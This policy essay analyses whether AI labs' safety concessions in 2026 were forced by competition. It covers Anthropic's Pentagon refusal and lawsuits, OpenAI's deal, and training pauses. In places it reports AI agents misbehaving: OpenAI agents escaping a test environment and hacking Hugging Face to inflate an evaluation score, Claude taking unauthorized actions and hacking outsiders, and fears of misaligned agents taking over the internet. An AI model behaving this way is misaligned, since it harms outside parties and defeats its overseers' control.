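Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior Google executive, explained in a blog post that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it. They wanted companies and governments with democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security. When Hassabis and his co-founders sold their company to Google in 2014, they reportedly obtained a promise that the military would not use DeepMind's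 technology.

Hassabis and Manyika described a competition between countries. Someone can want the United States to stay ahead of China and still think Google should leave weapons to other companies, so their argument works only if Google's refusal would hold the country back or make Google fall behind other labs. They did not claim this, and it would have been hard to support. Google had kept the pledge for more than six years and remained a frontier lab. In 2022, with the pledge in force, it won a share of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

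OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. The company removed those words in a rewrite that it said made the rules clearer, and The Intercept, a news site, revealed the change. OpenAI still banned using its models to develop weapons. It said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as helping a Pentagon research agency secure open-source software, and did not cite competition as a reason for the change. By the end of 2024 it was working with Anduril, a weapons company, on defences against drones.

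### Anthropic as a military supplier

Anthropic was an enthusiastic defence contractor before the dispute. In November 2024 it announced a partnership with Amazon and Palantir, a data analysis company with large military contracts, to supply Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

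The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of Anthropic's military work. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, had used Claude Gov, a special version of Claude, since March 2025. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

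Anthropic had also relaxed its rules for this customer. By January 2026 its terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not enforce either limit by technical means. It could not see the Department's prompts or read the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitoring recorded.

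### The demand and the refusal

In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits.

Anthropic had different reasons for the two limits. It objected to autonomous weapons because it thought current models would make mistakes that endangered soldiers and civilians. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* called mass surveillance of Americans a violation of fundamental rights. Amodei also told the Department that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. An "all lawful uses" clause would not address that concern, because the surveillance could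 be legal.

The Pentagon's best argument was that elected officials and the courts determine what the military may do, and a private company that adds its own prohibitions overrules them without any democratic mandate. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, also said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Department to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. No commander would want to do that in the middle of an operation. Amodei answered that the Department made the military decisions and could choose another supplier, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch.

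At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Department, anyone affiliated with the Department, or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei called these threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

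Anthropic announced its refusal on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about revised contract language, writing "I think we are very close here."

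### What OpenAI signed

Sam Altman announced OpenAI's own agreement with the Department within hours of Hegseth's declaration. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives two reasons for signing. The company thought the military needed strong AI because potential adversaries were adopting it, and it wanted to calm the conflict between the government and the labs. OpenAI also opposed the supply-chain designation and asked the Department to offer every lab the same terms and to settle with Anthropic.

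OpenAI says it shares both of Anthropic's limits and has a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The two companies' limits differ in wording and enforcement.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement, as amended on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control |
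| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, cloud-only access, OpenAI's own filters, OpenAI staff with security clearances |

OpenAI has better means of enforcement because it can run and update filters on its own models, while Anthropic relied on the Department to keep its word. OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, which its cloud-only agreement doesn't allow. This restriction would stop a drone from carrying the model on board, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets over a network connection.

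Anthropic asked for stronger prohibitions than those in OpenAI's contract. OpenAI's limit on weapons applies only where existing rules require human control, and the Department writes some of those rules. OpenAI replies that its contract holds the Department to current standards even if they later change. The published text cites a dated directive on testing autonomous systems, but the clause on human control gives no date. The surveillance limit covers only intentional surveillance, so it may not address Anthropic's worry about a model collecting more than anyone intended.

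Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, said Anthropic had rejected the same compromise that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI accepted, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. An Anthropic spokesperson had told Fortune that the Pentagon's last offer contained "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater". That was too harsh on at least OpenAI's filters, which could block some uses that Anthropic's contract only forbade.

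Altman later admitted that OpenAI had rushed and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI added the explicit language on domestic surveillance three days after reaching the agreement. The Department confirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services without a new contract. OpenAI could evidently get better terms than it had first accepted, and the public argument over Anthropic's refusal probably helped it do so.

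OpenAI gave patriotic and diplomatic reasons for taking the contract, and did not say that it needed the contract to stay at the frontier. One can find those reasons persuasive without believing that competition forced OpenAI to take the contract.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Department had relied on two laws. The law firm Jones Walker explains that one is a narrow statute on military supply chains. Anthropic challenged its use in a California district court, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. The other law applies to procurement across the federal government, and challenges to its use go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

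In California, District Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The military statute concerns the risk that an adversary might sabotage a system, but Anthropic had no way to access, change or switch off a model once the Department had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and Lin found that this distrust rested mainly on the company's public statements.

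In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the other designation, and on 25 September it upheld it by two votes to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility and that he had not exceeded his powers. Both judges in the majority had stressed at the May hearing how unpredictable AI models are, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

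On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad intent (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, since it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the designation that the panel upheld remains in force.

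### The feared cost and the actual cost

Anthropic told the California court that if the measures took full effect, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the Department. It put the loss at "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026.

The immediate damage was much smaller. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies stopped using Claude. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and investors raised similar concerns.

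Accounts differ on what happened to the military agreement. The Clearinghouse says that the Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but government lawyers argued in California that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue (a year's revenue at the current pace), which *Two Anthropics* puts at roughly $10 billion in late 2025.

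Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached roughly $47 billion by early May 2026, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. That was nearly five times the figure for late 2025, before the refusal. A loss of $5 billion over the year, a plausible reading of "multiple billions", would equal less than six weeks' revenue at the May rate. The company's valuation also rose steeply that spring.

Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute, and this comparison cannot rule that out. But the competitive-necessity defence requires a threat to a lab's place at the frontier, and Anthropic kept its place and was ahead of its rivals by the autumn.

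A more serious objection to using these figures is that Anthropic never suffered the full punishment. Hegseth had ordered military contractors to stop all business with the company. Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, are military contractors. A lasting ban on dealing with them could have destroyed Anthropic, which losing the Pentagon as a customer could not have done.

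Lin ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose this boycott, and her March order had stopped it after less than four weeks. The government argued that Anthropic's rising valuation showed it had suffered no lasting harm, but she rejected this because her own order had restored normal conditions. The government also retreated in court, where its lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a summary from the law firm Wiley. Anthropic could withstand the consequences of refusing partly because it could sue and win quickly.

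The narrower designation remained in force because the D.C. Circuit never suspended it. In April the court described Anthropic's likely loss as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", and revenue over the following month fits that description.

The refusal may harm Anthropic further. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned in its stock market filing of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and of customers delaying purchases or demanding extra protections.

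The dispute may also have made the government quicker to act against Anthropic on other matters. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by taking both models offline for everyone. Fortune (2026) counted this as a second blacklisting. The government cited national security, and Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, so the order could have come even without the Pentagon dispute. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, thinks conflict between the company and the government was inevitable as the models became more powerful.

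### Reputation and recruitment

The refusal brought Anthropic admirers as well as enemies. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig called the company's statement "a beautiful act of integrity and principle", according to Fortune. That weekend, Claude overtook ChatGPT to top the free download chart in Apple's American app store. Each new subscriber brings in little money compared with a large defence contract, but the publicity reached millions of people who had never used Claude.

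The effect on hiring is harder to measure. Employees of two competitors, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon agreement. Given what Amodei says about why people join Anthropic, the refusal probably helped Anthropic recruit, but there are no public figures on how many people joined because of it.

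Thompson argues that Anthropic uses its belief in its own commitment to safety to justify both favouring its business and challenging the government. In *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway*, Constantin (2026) connects the company's isolation with its commercial success. If they are right, a critic who accuses Anthropic of racing can explain its refusal of the Pentagon's terms as good marketing.

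That explanation is more convincing in hindsight. On 26 February Amodei faced a threat to cut the company off from the government and all the military's partners, and he could not know that a judge would intervene within a month. A company concerned only with winning would have had good reason to take the deal, or at least to sign something like OpenAI's terms. Anthropic had accepted Gulf money seven months earlier, when refusing was much less risky, so the size of the threat doesn't explain which of the two it refused. The refusal is among the best evidence that some of Anthropic's limits are more than advertising.

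### Could the other labs have refused?

A defender of OpenAI and Google could say that Anthropic survived because it had unusual advantages, including a model so good that the government still wanted it. In April, while the Pentagon was still calling Anthropic a security risk, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model. A lab with a weaker model or fewer private customers might not have survived.

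But OpenAI and Google were strong enough that either could probably have kept a limit on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. OpenAI had more users than Anthropic, and Google had profits from its other businesses. Their Pentagon agreements of July 2025 had the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's, and losing that much would have been trivial for Google and minor for OpenAI. The government's reaction to Anthropic suggests, however, that keeping the limit would have been unpleasant.

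Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms undermines claims that a lab must accept a particular contract or investor, but it has little bearing on whether Anthropic could have stopped development for a year. The company turned down one customer's terms while continuing to sell to everyone else and to train new models. A long pause in training would threaten its lead much more directly.

Anthropic also had more to lose by refusing because other labs were willing to sign. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department within hours of the deadline. OpenAI says that several labs broadly share its limits. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's wording, the Department would have had to accept it or do without the best American models. That would have been an assurance game, in which no lab would have lost much by holding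 back as long as the others did too, but the labs had no arrangement for acting together.

Congress could write the two limits into law. The Pentagon's complaint that a company was overruling elected officials would then no longer apply, and no lab could win a contract by offering weaker terms. Anthropic's refusal left the military legally free to seek the two uses of AI from another supplier.

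## Delays that labs chose in 2026

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms without slowing its own research, but both it and OpenAI held back a model or stopped some of their training in 2026, with no agreement that the other would do the same. They did this even though the labs say none of them can slow down alone. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' petition that made this claim, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

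The US government forced other delays on them that year. Export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for several weeks, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Those delays aren't evidence of what a lab would choose, but they help show how close the two companies were.

### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. Until then, only a small group of cyber-defence partners could use them, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software that people had missed for nearly two decades, Axios reported. Early access gave defenders a chance to fix such flaws before attackers could use the model to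 find them. Anthropic was waiting for stronger safeguards that would make it harder for customers to use the model to attack other people's computers.

Amodei wrote in October that "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders cannot check this directly, because the size of a lead depends on models that rivals have not released. But the US government's treatment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which came out in June, suggests that he was roughly right. Officials judged that it had capabilities similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's model. So OpenAI had a comparable model, at least in the respect that worried officials, no more than about four months after Anthropic did, and by that measure Anthropic's wait used up most of its lead.

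Chinese developers took longer. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. That was eight months after Anthropic first had such a model, and defenders had access to Mythos for up to four of those months before its general release.

A shortage of computing capacity could also explain part of the decision to wait, though probably not all of it. Anthropic may not have had enough computers that spring to offer a large, expensive model to everybody. The timing fits, since the company announced new capacity from several suppliers in May and opened access in June. But a company that only lacks computers can raise its prices or limit how much each customer uses, and it has no particular reason to choose partners for their work on cyber defence. If Anthropic could not have served many more customers anyway, it would have lost fewer sales by waiting.

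Publicity alone probably doesn't explain why the company kept its best product from most of its customers for four months, though calling a model too dangerous to sell may well have been excellent advertising.

The delay also hurt Anthropic's sales more than its research, because the company could keep using the model to help build the next one.

### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face breach

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get a better score on a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents also hacked four other services, according to Fortune (2026).

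OpenAI first stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and error to earn a reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

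People usually call this a two-week pause, which is too short for the largest run and too broad for the company as a whole.

The two main reasons OpenAI gave were the breach and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI wanted time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. Under the new system, the company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

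Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI insisted the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. Sam Altman said more bluntly that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. If Altman is right, the pause was only partly voluntary, because a company whose agents have just broken out of its own test environment has to stop some of its work to find out how they did it. The pause is therefore stronger evidence that a lab can survive a delay than that it would freely choose one.

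Slowing the release of Astra was more clearly a choice. OpenAI announced that decision on 7 August, and a White House official said that the company had informed the government voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released the model 27 days later. Customers had evidently not deserted it, because within about a week, demand for Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported. (The same shortage of capacity means that an earlier release might not have brought in many more of them.)

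Competition may even have encouraged the pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other people who had led work on safety or on its mission. Labs that cite competitive necessity as a reason to go faster also compete for researchers, some of whom will leave a company they think is reckless.

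### Anthropic's less public pause

On 14 August, a week after OpenAI said it was slowing Astra, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. On 1 September it disclosed that it had paused some training too. Anthropic stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after disclosing incidents of its own in July, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also suspended outside cyber tests of those models and briefly suspended its own tests. Most of the training had resumed by September.

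Anthropic had very probably already paused part of its training when it said that no pause was necessary. This doesn't contradict its statement, because stopping certain training environments is a much smaller step than pausing a model. Still, a company that wants rivals to follow its example should tell them when it slows down.

Starting in April, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work.

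Both labs lost some weeks of training at about the same time, so each pause put the lab at less of a disadvantage than it would have if the other lab had kept going. The summer is therefore a poor test of whether one lab can slow down alone.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, welcomed the pauses and suggested that next time the labs should act before a loss of control.

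### The September essay

Amodei, who published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, had two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Amodei also thought that a group of agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

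Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026, he thought models were capable enough to study, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before they became critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk.

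The essay proposed that every frontier lab accept embedded evaluators, that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Accepting evaluators was the only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own. Amodei said that slowing the pace required coordination across the industry, and that some forms of coordination were legally difficult without government support. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

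That is the position of a constrained actor, and it was comfortable for Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 because Anthropic was ahead. Two and a half months later, Anthropic slowed part of its work without waiting for coordination.

### The November delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

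Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. There were rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, but the company did not confirm them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated. If Amodei's account is accurate, this was the proactive delay that Roon had asked for.

Anthropic took several other measures alongside the delay:

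- It was moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens of others indefinitely.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better protection against misuse.
- It adopted an experimental 14-day wait after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported.

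Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic's voluntary one. Of the measures listed, the transfer of staff may slow development the most, because a delayed run can start in January, but people who have moved indefinitely will also be unavailable for the next model.

Amodei still rejected stopping or pausing AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

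Archimedes, a commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), suggested that the delay might be part of a normal cycle, in which Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and was ready to spend the time and computing power on later stages of training anyway. Another user replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose such a trick. The embedded evaluators, who had begun working at Anthropic by then, would be well placed to compare its plans for November with how it used its computers.

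After Anthropic announced the delay, its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company had made its record stock market debut only 11 days earlier and was worth around $1 trillion, so the rise added about $70 billion to its value. Share prices move for many reasons, and investors may have liked the prospect of fewer accidents or expected the delay to cost very little. Even so, the rise is evidence against the idea that investors will abandon a lab as soon as it slows down.

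### Why six weeks might postpone danger by only three days

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that postponing the pretraining run would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the true figure is probably a little higher.

The group uses a model of AI takeoff, a period in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. The forecasters assumed that one pretraining run started six weeks late while research and development continued. During those weeks, Anthropic's researchers can still run experiments, improve algorithms and train existing models further, with help from the best AI they already have. They can then apply what they learn to the postponed run. Anthropic mainly loses the extra help that a better model would have given its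 researchers for six weeks.

Losing an estimated two and a half days of progress over a six-week (42-day) delay is equivalent to doing research about 6% more slowly during that time. If Anthropic had stopped all its research, it would have lost something much closer to the full 42 days.

The 14-day wait could matter more, even though it looks shorter. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout a takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days.

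The wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model, whereas Anthropic postponed only one run. If a lab loses four or five days on each of eight successive models, it ends up more than a month behind where it would have been. Each loss is shorter than the wait itself because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Anthropic has adopted the wait as an experiment, so these estimates apply only if it keeps the rule when models become much more useful for research.

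All of these delays are much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September. Gould and Bostock calculate that even the 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. His group would prefer the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate one.

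Anthropic said it wanted to secure the next model's weights before training it. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if the delay did not postpone dangerous capabilities, so the 2-to-3-day estimate does not show whether the delay was worthwhile.

The estimate affects how much of a sacrifice the delay was. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and it may be for customers waiting for the next Claude. But if Anthropic's research falls behind by only a few days, the company can make up much of the time later, and the delay is a smaller sacrifice than its length suggests.

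### Avoidable concessions, or a lead to spend?

The delays differed a good deal in what the labs stopped.

| Delay | Length | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos | About 4 months | General release | Access for cyber-defence partners; Anthropic's research |
| OpenAI, after the breach | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Smaller runs, other research, products |
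| Anthropic, after its own incidents | Several weeks | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Other training |
| Anthropic, November | At least 6 weeks | Pretraining of the next model | Other research; sales of current models |

The labs may have been able to avoid some of their earlier concessions, such as giving outside testers only a few days with a model. The gaps between labs support this. If "a few months" means three, two more weeks of testing would use up about a sixth of a typical gap.

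A lab does not need to be ahead to delay a release by six weeks. A lab with a three-month lead would still be about seven weeks ahead after the delay, and one with a one-month lead would be about two weeks behind but still at the frontier. OpenAI had no clear lead in August 2026, but it still delayed, and then had trouble supplying the model to everyone who wanted it.

The other inference is that Anthropic slowed down because its lead was large enough to give some up. By Amodei's account, it was several months ahead in February, the month it dropped its pause commitment. Holding back Mythos therefore reduced its lead but did not put it behind. It was ahead again when it called for a slowdown in September, and by late November it had also successfully listed on the stock market.

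Amodei also says that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which leaves room for a six-week delay. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that this lead is large enough for the United States to take reasonable precautions. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thinks Anthropic has become less worried about China because American labs have made it harder for Chinese companies to train on American models' outputs. He adds that safety problems that autumn had already slowed OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, by about as much as Anthropic's own delay.

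Anthropic had also held back the first Claude in 2022, until OpenAI released a popular chatbot. It released Mythos to the general public in the same month that OpenAI released a model with comparable capabilities. The timing could be a coincidence, since Anthropic says it was waiting for safeguards, but in both cases it held its model back for about as long as it was ahead.

The gap data fit both inferences, and I think both are partly right. The delays are strong evidence that a lab had a choice when it made a concession that saved days or weeks, such as shortened testing. They are much weaker evidence about a long pause. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and stopped for a year, it would end up about nine months behind its American rivals, which is roughly how far behind Amodei places the Chinese labs. We also can't tell from a few weeks of delay whether Anthropic could have paid for frontier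 research with much less capital.

Using a lead for safety is also different from racing. A company that cared only about winning would have used its advantage in February to sign up customers, and would have started pretraining in November. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it sets the company back in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. The November delay is the best evidence so far that it sometimes accepts such a setback to do the right thing, because Anthropic says no incident or regulator compelled the delay.

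But a lab that delays only when it has a lead is unlikely to delay when the race is closest, and Amodei says the race is usually close. Anthropic has promised to postpone the run again if its safeguards are not ready in January, but that promise will be harder to keep if another lab has overtaken it by then.

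## What the cases share and where they differ

The table below applies the five tests to the seven cases. In the last row, the labs gave up time instead of a safeguard, so the verdicts there mainly show how cautious the labs were able to be.

| Case | Necessity | Alternatives | Candour | Reversibility | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's move to the frontier | Good for staying near it, weak for leading | A close second place | Poor, since improved | Harder every year | Good but late |
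| Anthropic's Gulf investors | Weak after 2025 | Other investors, smaller stakes | Leaked | Largely permanent | No campaign |
| Shortened tests | Weak | Plenty | Mostly denied | Easy, but did not last | A European code |
| Rival-contingent clauses | Untested | Fixed limits on risk | OpenAI good, Google poor | Partly built in at OpenAI | Weak |
| Anthropic's pause commitment | Pressure not yet present | Keep the promise and its exception | Announced, but late | Conditions that rarely bind | Late |
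| Military work at Google and OpenAI | Hardly claimed | Narrow limits, as at Anthropic | Mixed | OpenAI tightened its terms | Little |
| Delays in 2026 | Weeks were affordable | Longer delays | OpenAI prompt, Anthropic slower | Temporary by design | Anthropic wants a legal wait |

The case for competitive necessity is strongest for Anthropic's decisions to stay near the frontier and to widen its search for investors in 2025, both of which concerned the money needed to build large models at all. The case is much weaker for reducing safeguards. Two more weeks of testing would have hurt OpenAI very little, and Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment when the commitment was not yet holding the company back.

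How the public found out depended largely on whether the lab had written the old standard down. Google announced the end of its weapons pledge, Anthropic announced the end of its pause commitment, and both OpenAI and Google published their clauses that depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's understanding with early supporters about its rank among AI labs was only spoken, and people learned that it had lapsed from a product launch. They learned about the search for Gulf money from a leaked memo, and about the shorter tests at OpenAI from anonymous insiders. But OpenAI deleted its written ban on military uses without drawing attention to it, and Google did the same with its option to pause. Still, the overall pattern is a reason to want written commitments even from a company that can revise them, because revising one usually forces the company to explain itself.

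The labs made surprisingly few of these concessions under pressure they already felt. The clearest examples of ones they did are the shortened tests of 2024 and 2025, which were also the easiest concessions to undo. The clauses that depend on what rivals do and the end of the pause commitment anticipated pressure that had not arrived, and they matter most for models more dangerous than the ones the labs had at the time. A lab that concedes in advance never finds out whether it could have kept the safeguard, though a defender can say that a company has to write its policy before the emergency.

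No lab has fully restored a commitment that it withdrew. OpenAI gave outside testers more time in 2025, but not for long, and it strengthened its Pentagon agreement within days of reaching it. One complete reversal went the other way, according to Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Shaya Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before leaving in the summer of 2026. Anthropic had decided to stop offering zero data retention, under which it keeps no record of a business customer's exchanges with Claude, and then changed its mind. Zarkesh counts this as a safety policy giving way to competitive pressure. (Such records help a company detect misuse, though many customers have good reasons for not wanting it to keep them.)

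### Nine complaints and nine sacrifices

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei argued about Anthropic's record by listing its decisions. Calvin, chief strategy officer at Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, posted a complaint on 19 October about how Anthropic had answered criticism of its leaked draft bill. Constantin reported that Amodei replied two days later with nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer.

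Amodei described Calvin's first four items, which concerned the scale of Anthropic's competition, as ordinary business. He defended the two about the company's safety policies as necessary for flexibility, but conceded that Anthropic could have handled the other three better: a letter to Congress, the remark about second place and the draft bill.

The letter concerned incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from that account. This case may be the most serious of the three, because lawmakers depend on developers for information about such incidents and nothing Anthropic's rivals did required it to give them the more reassuring interpretation.

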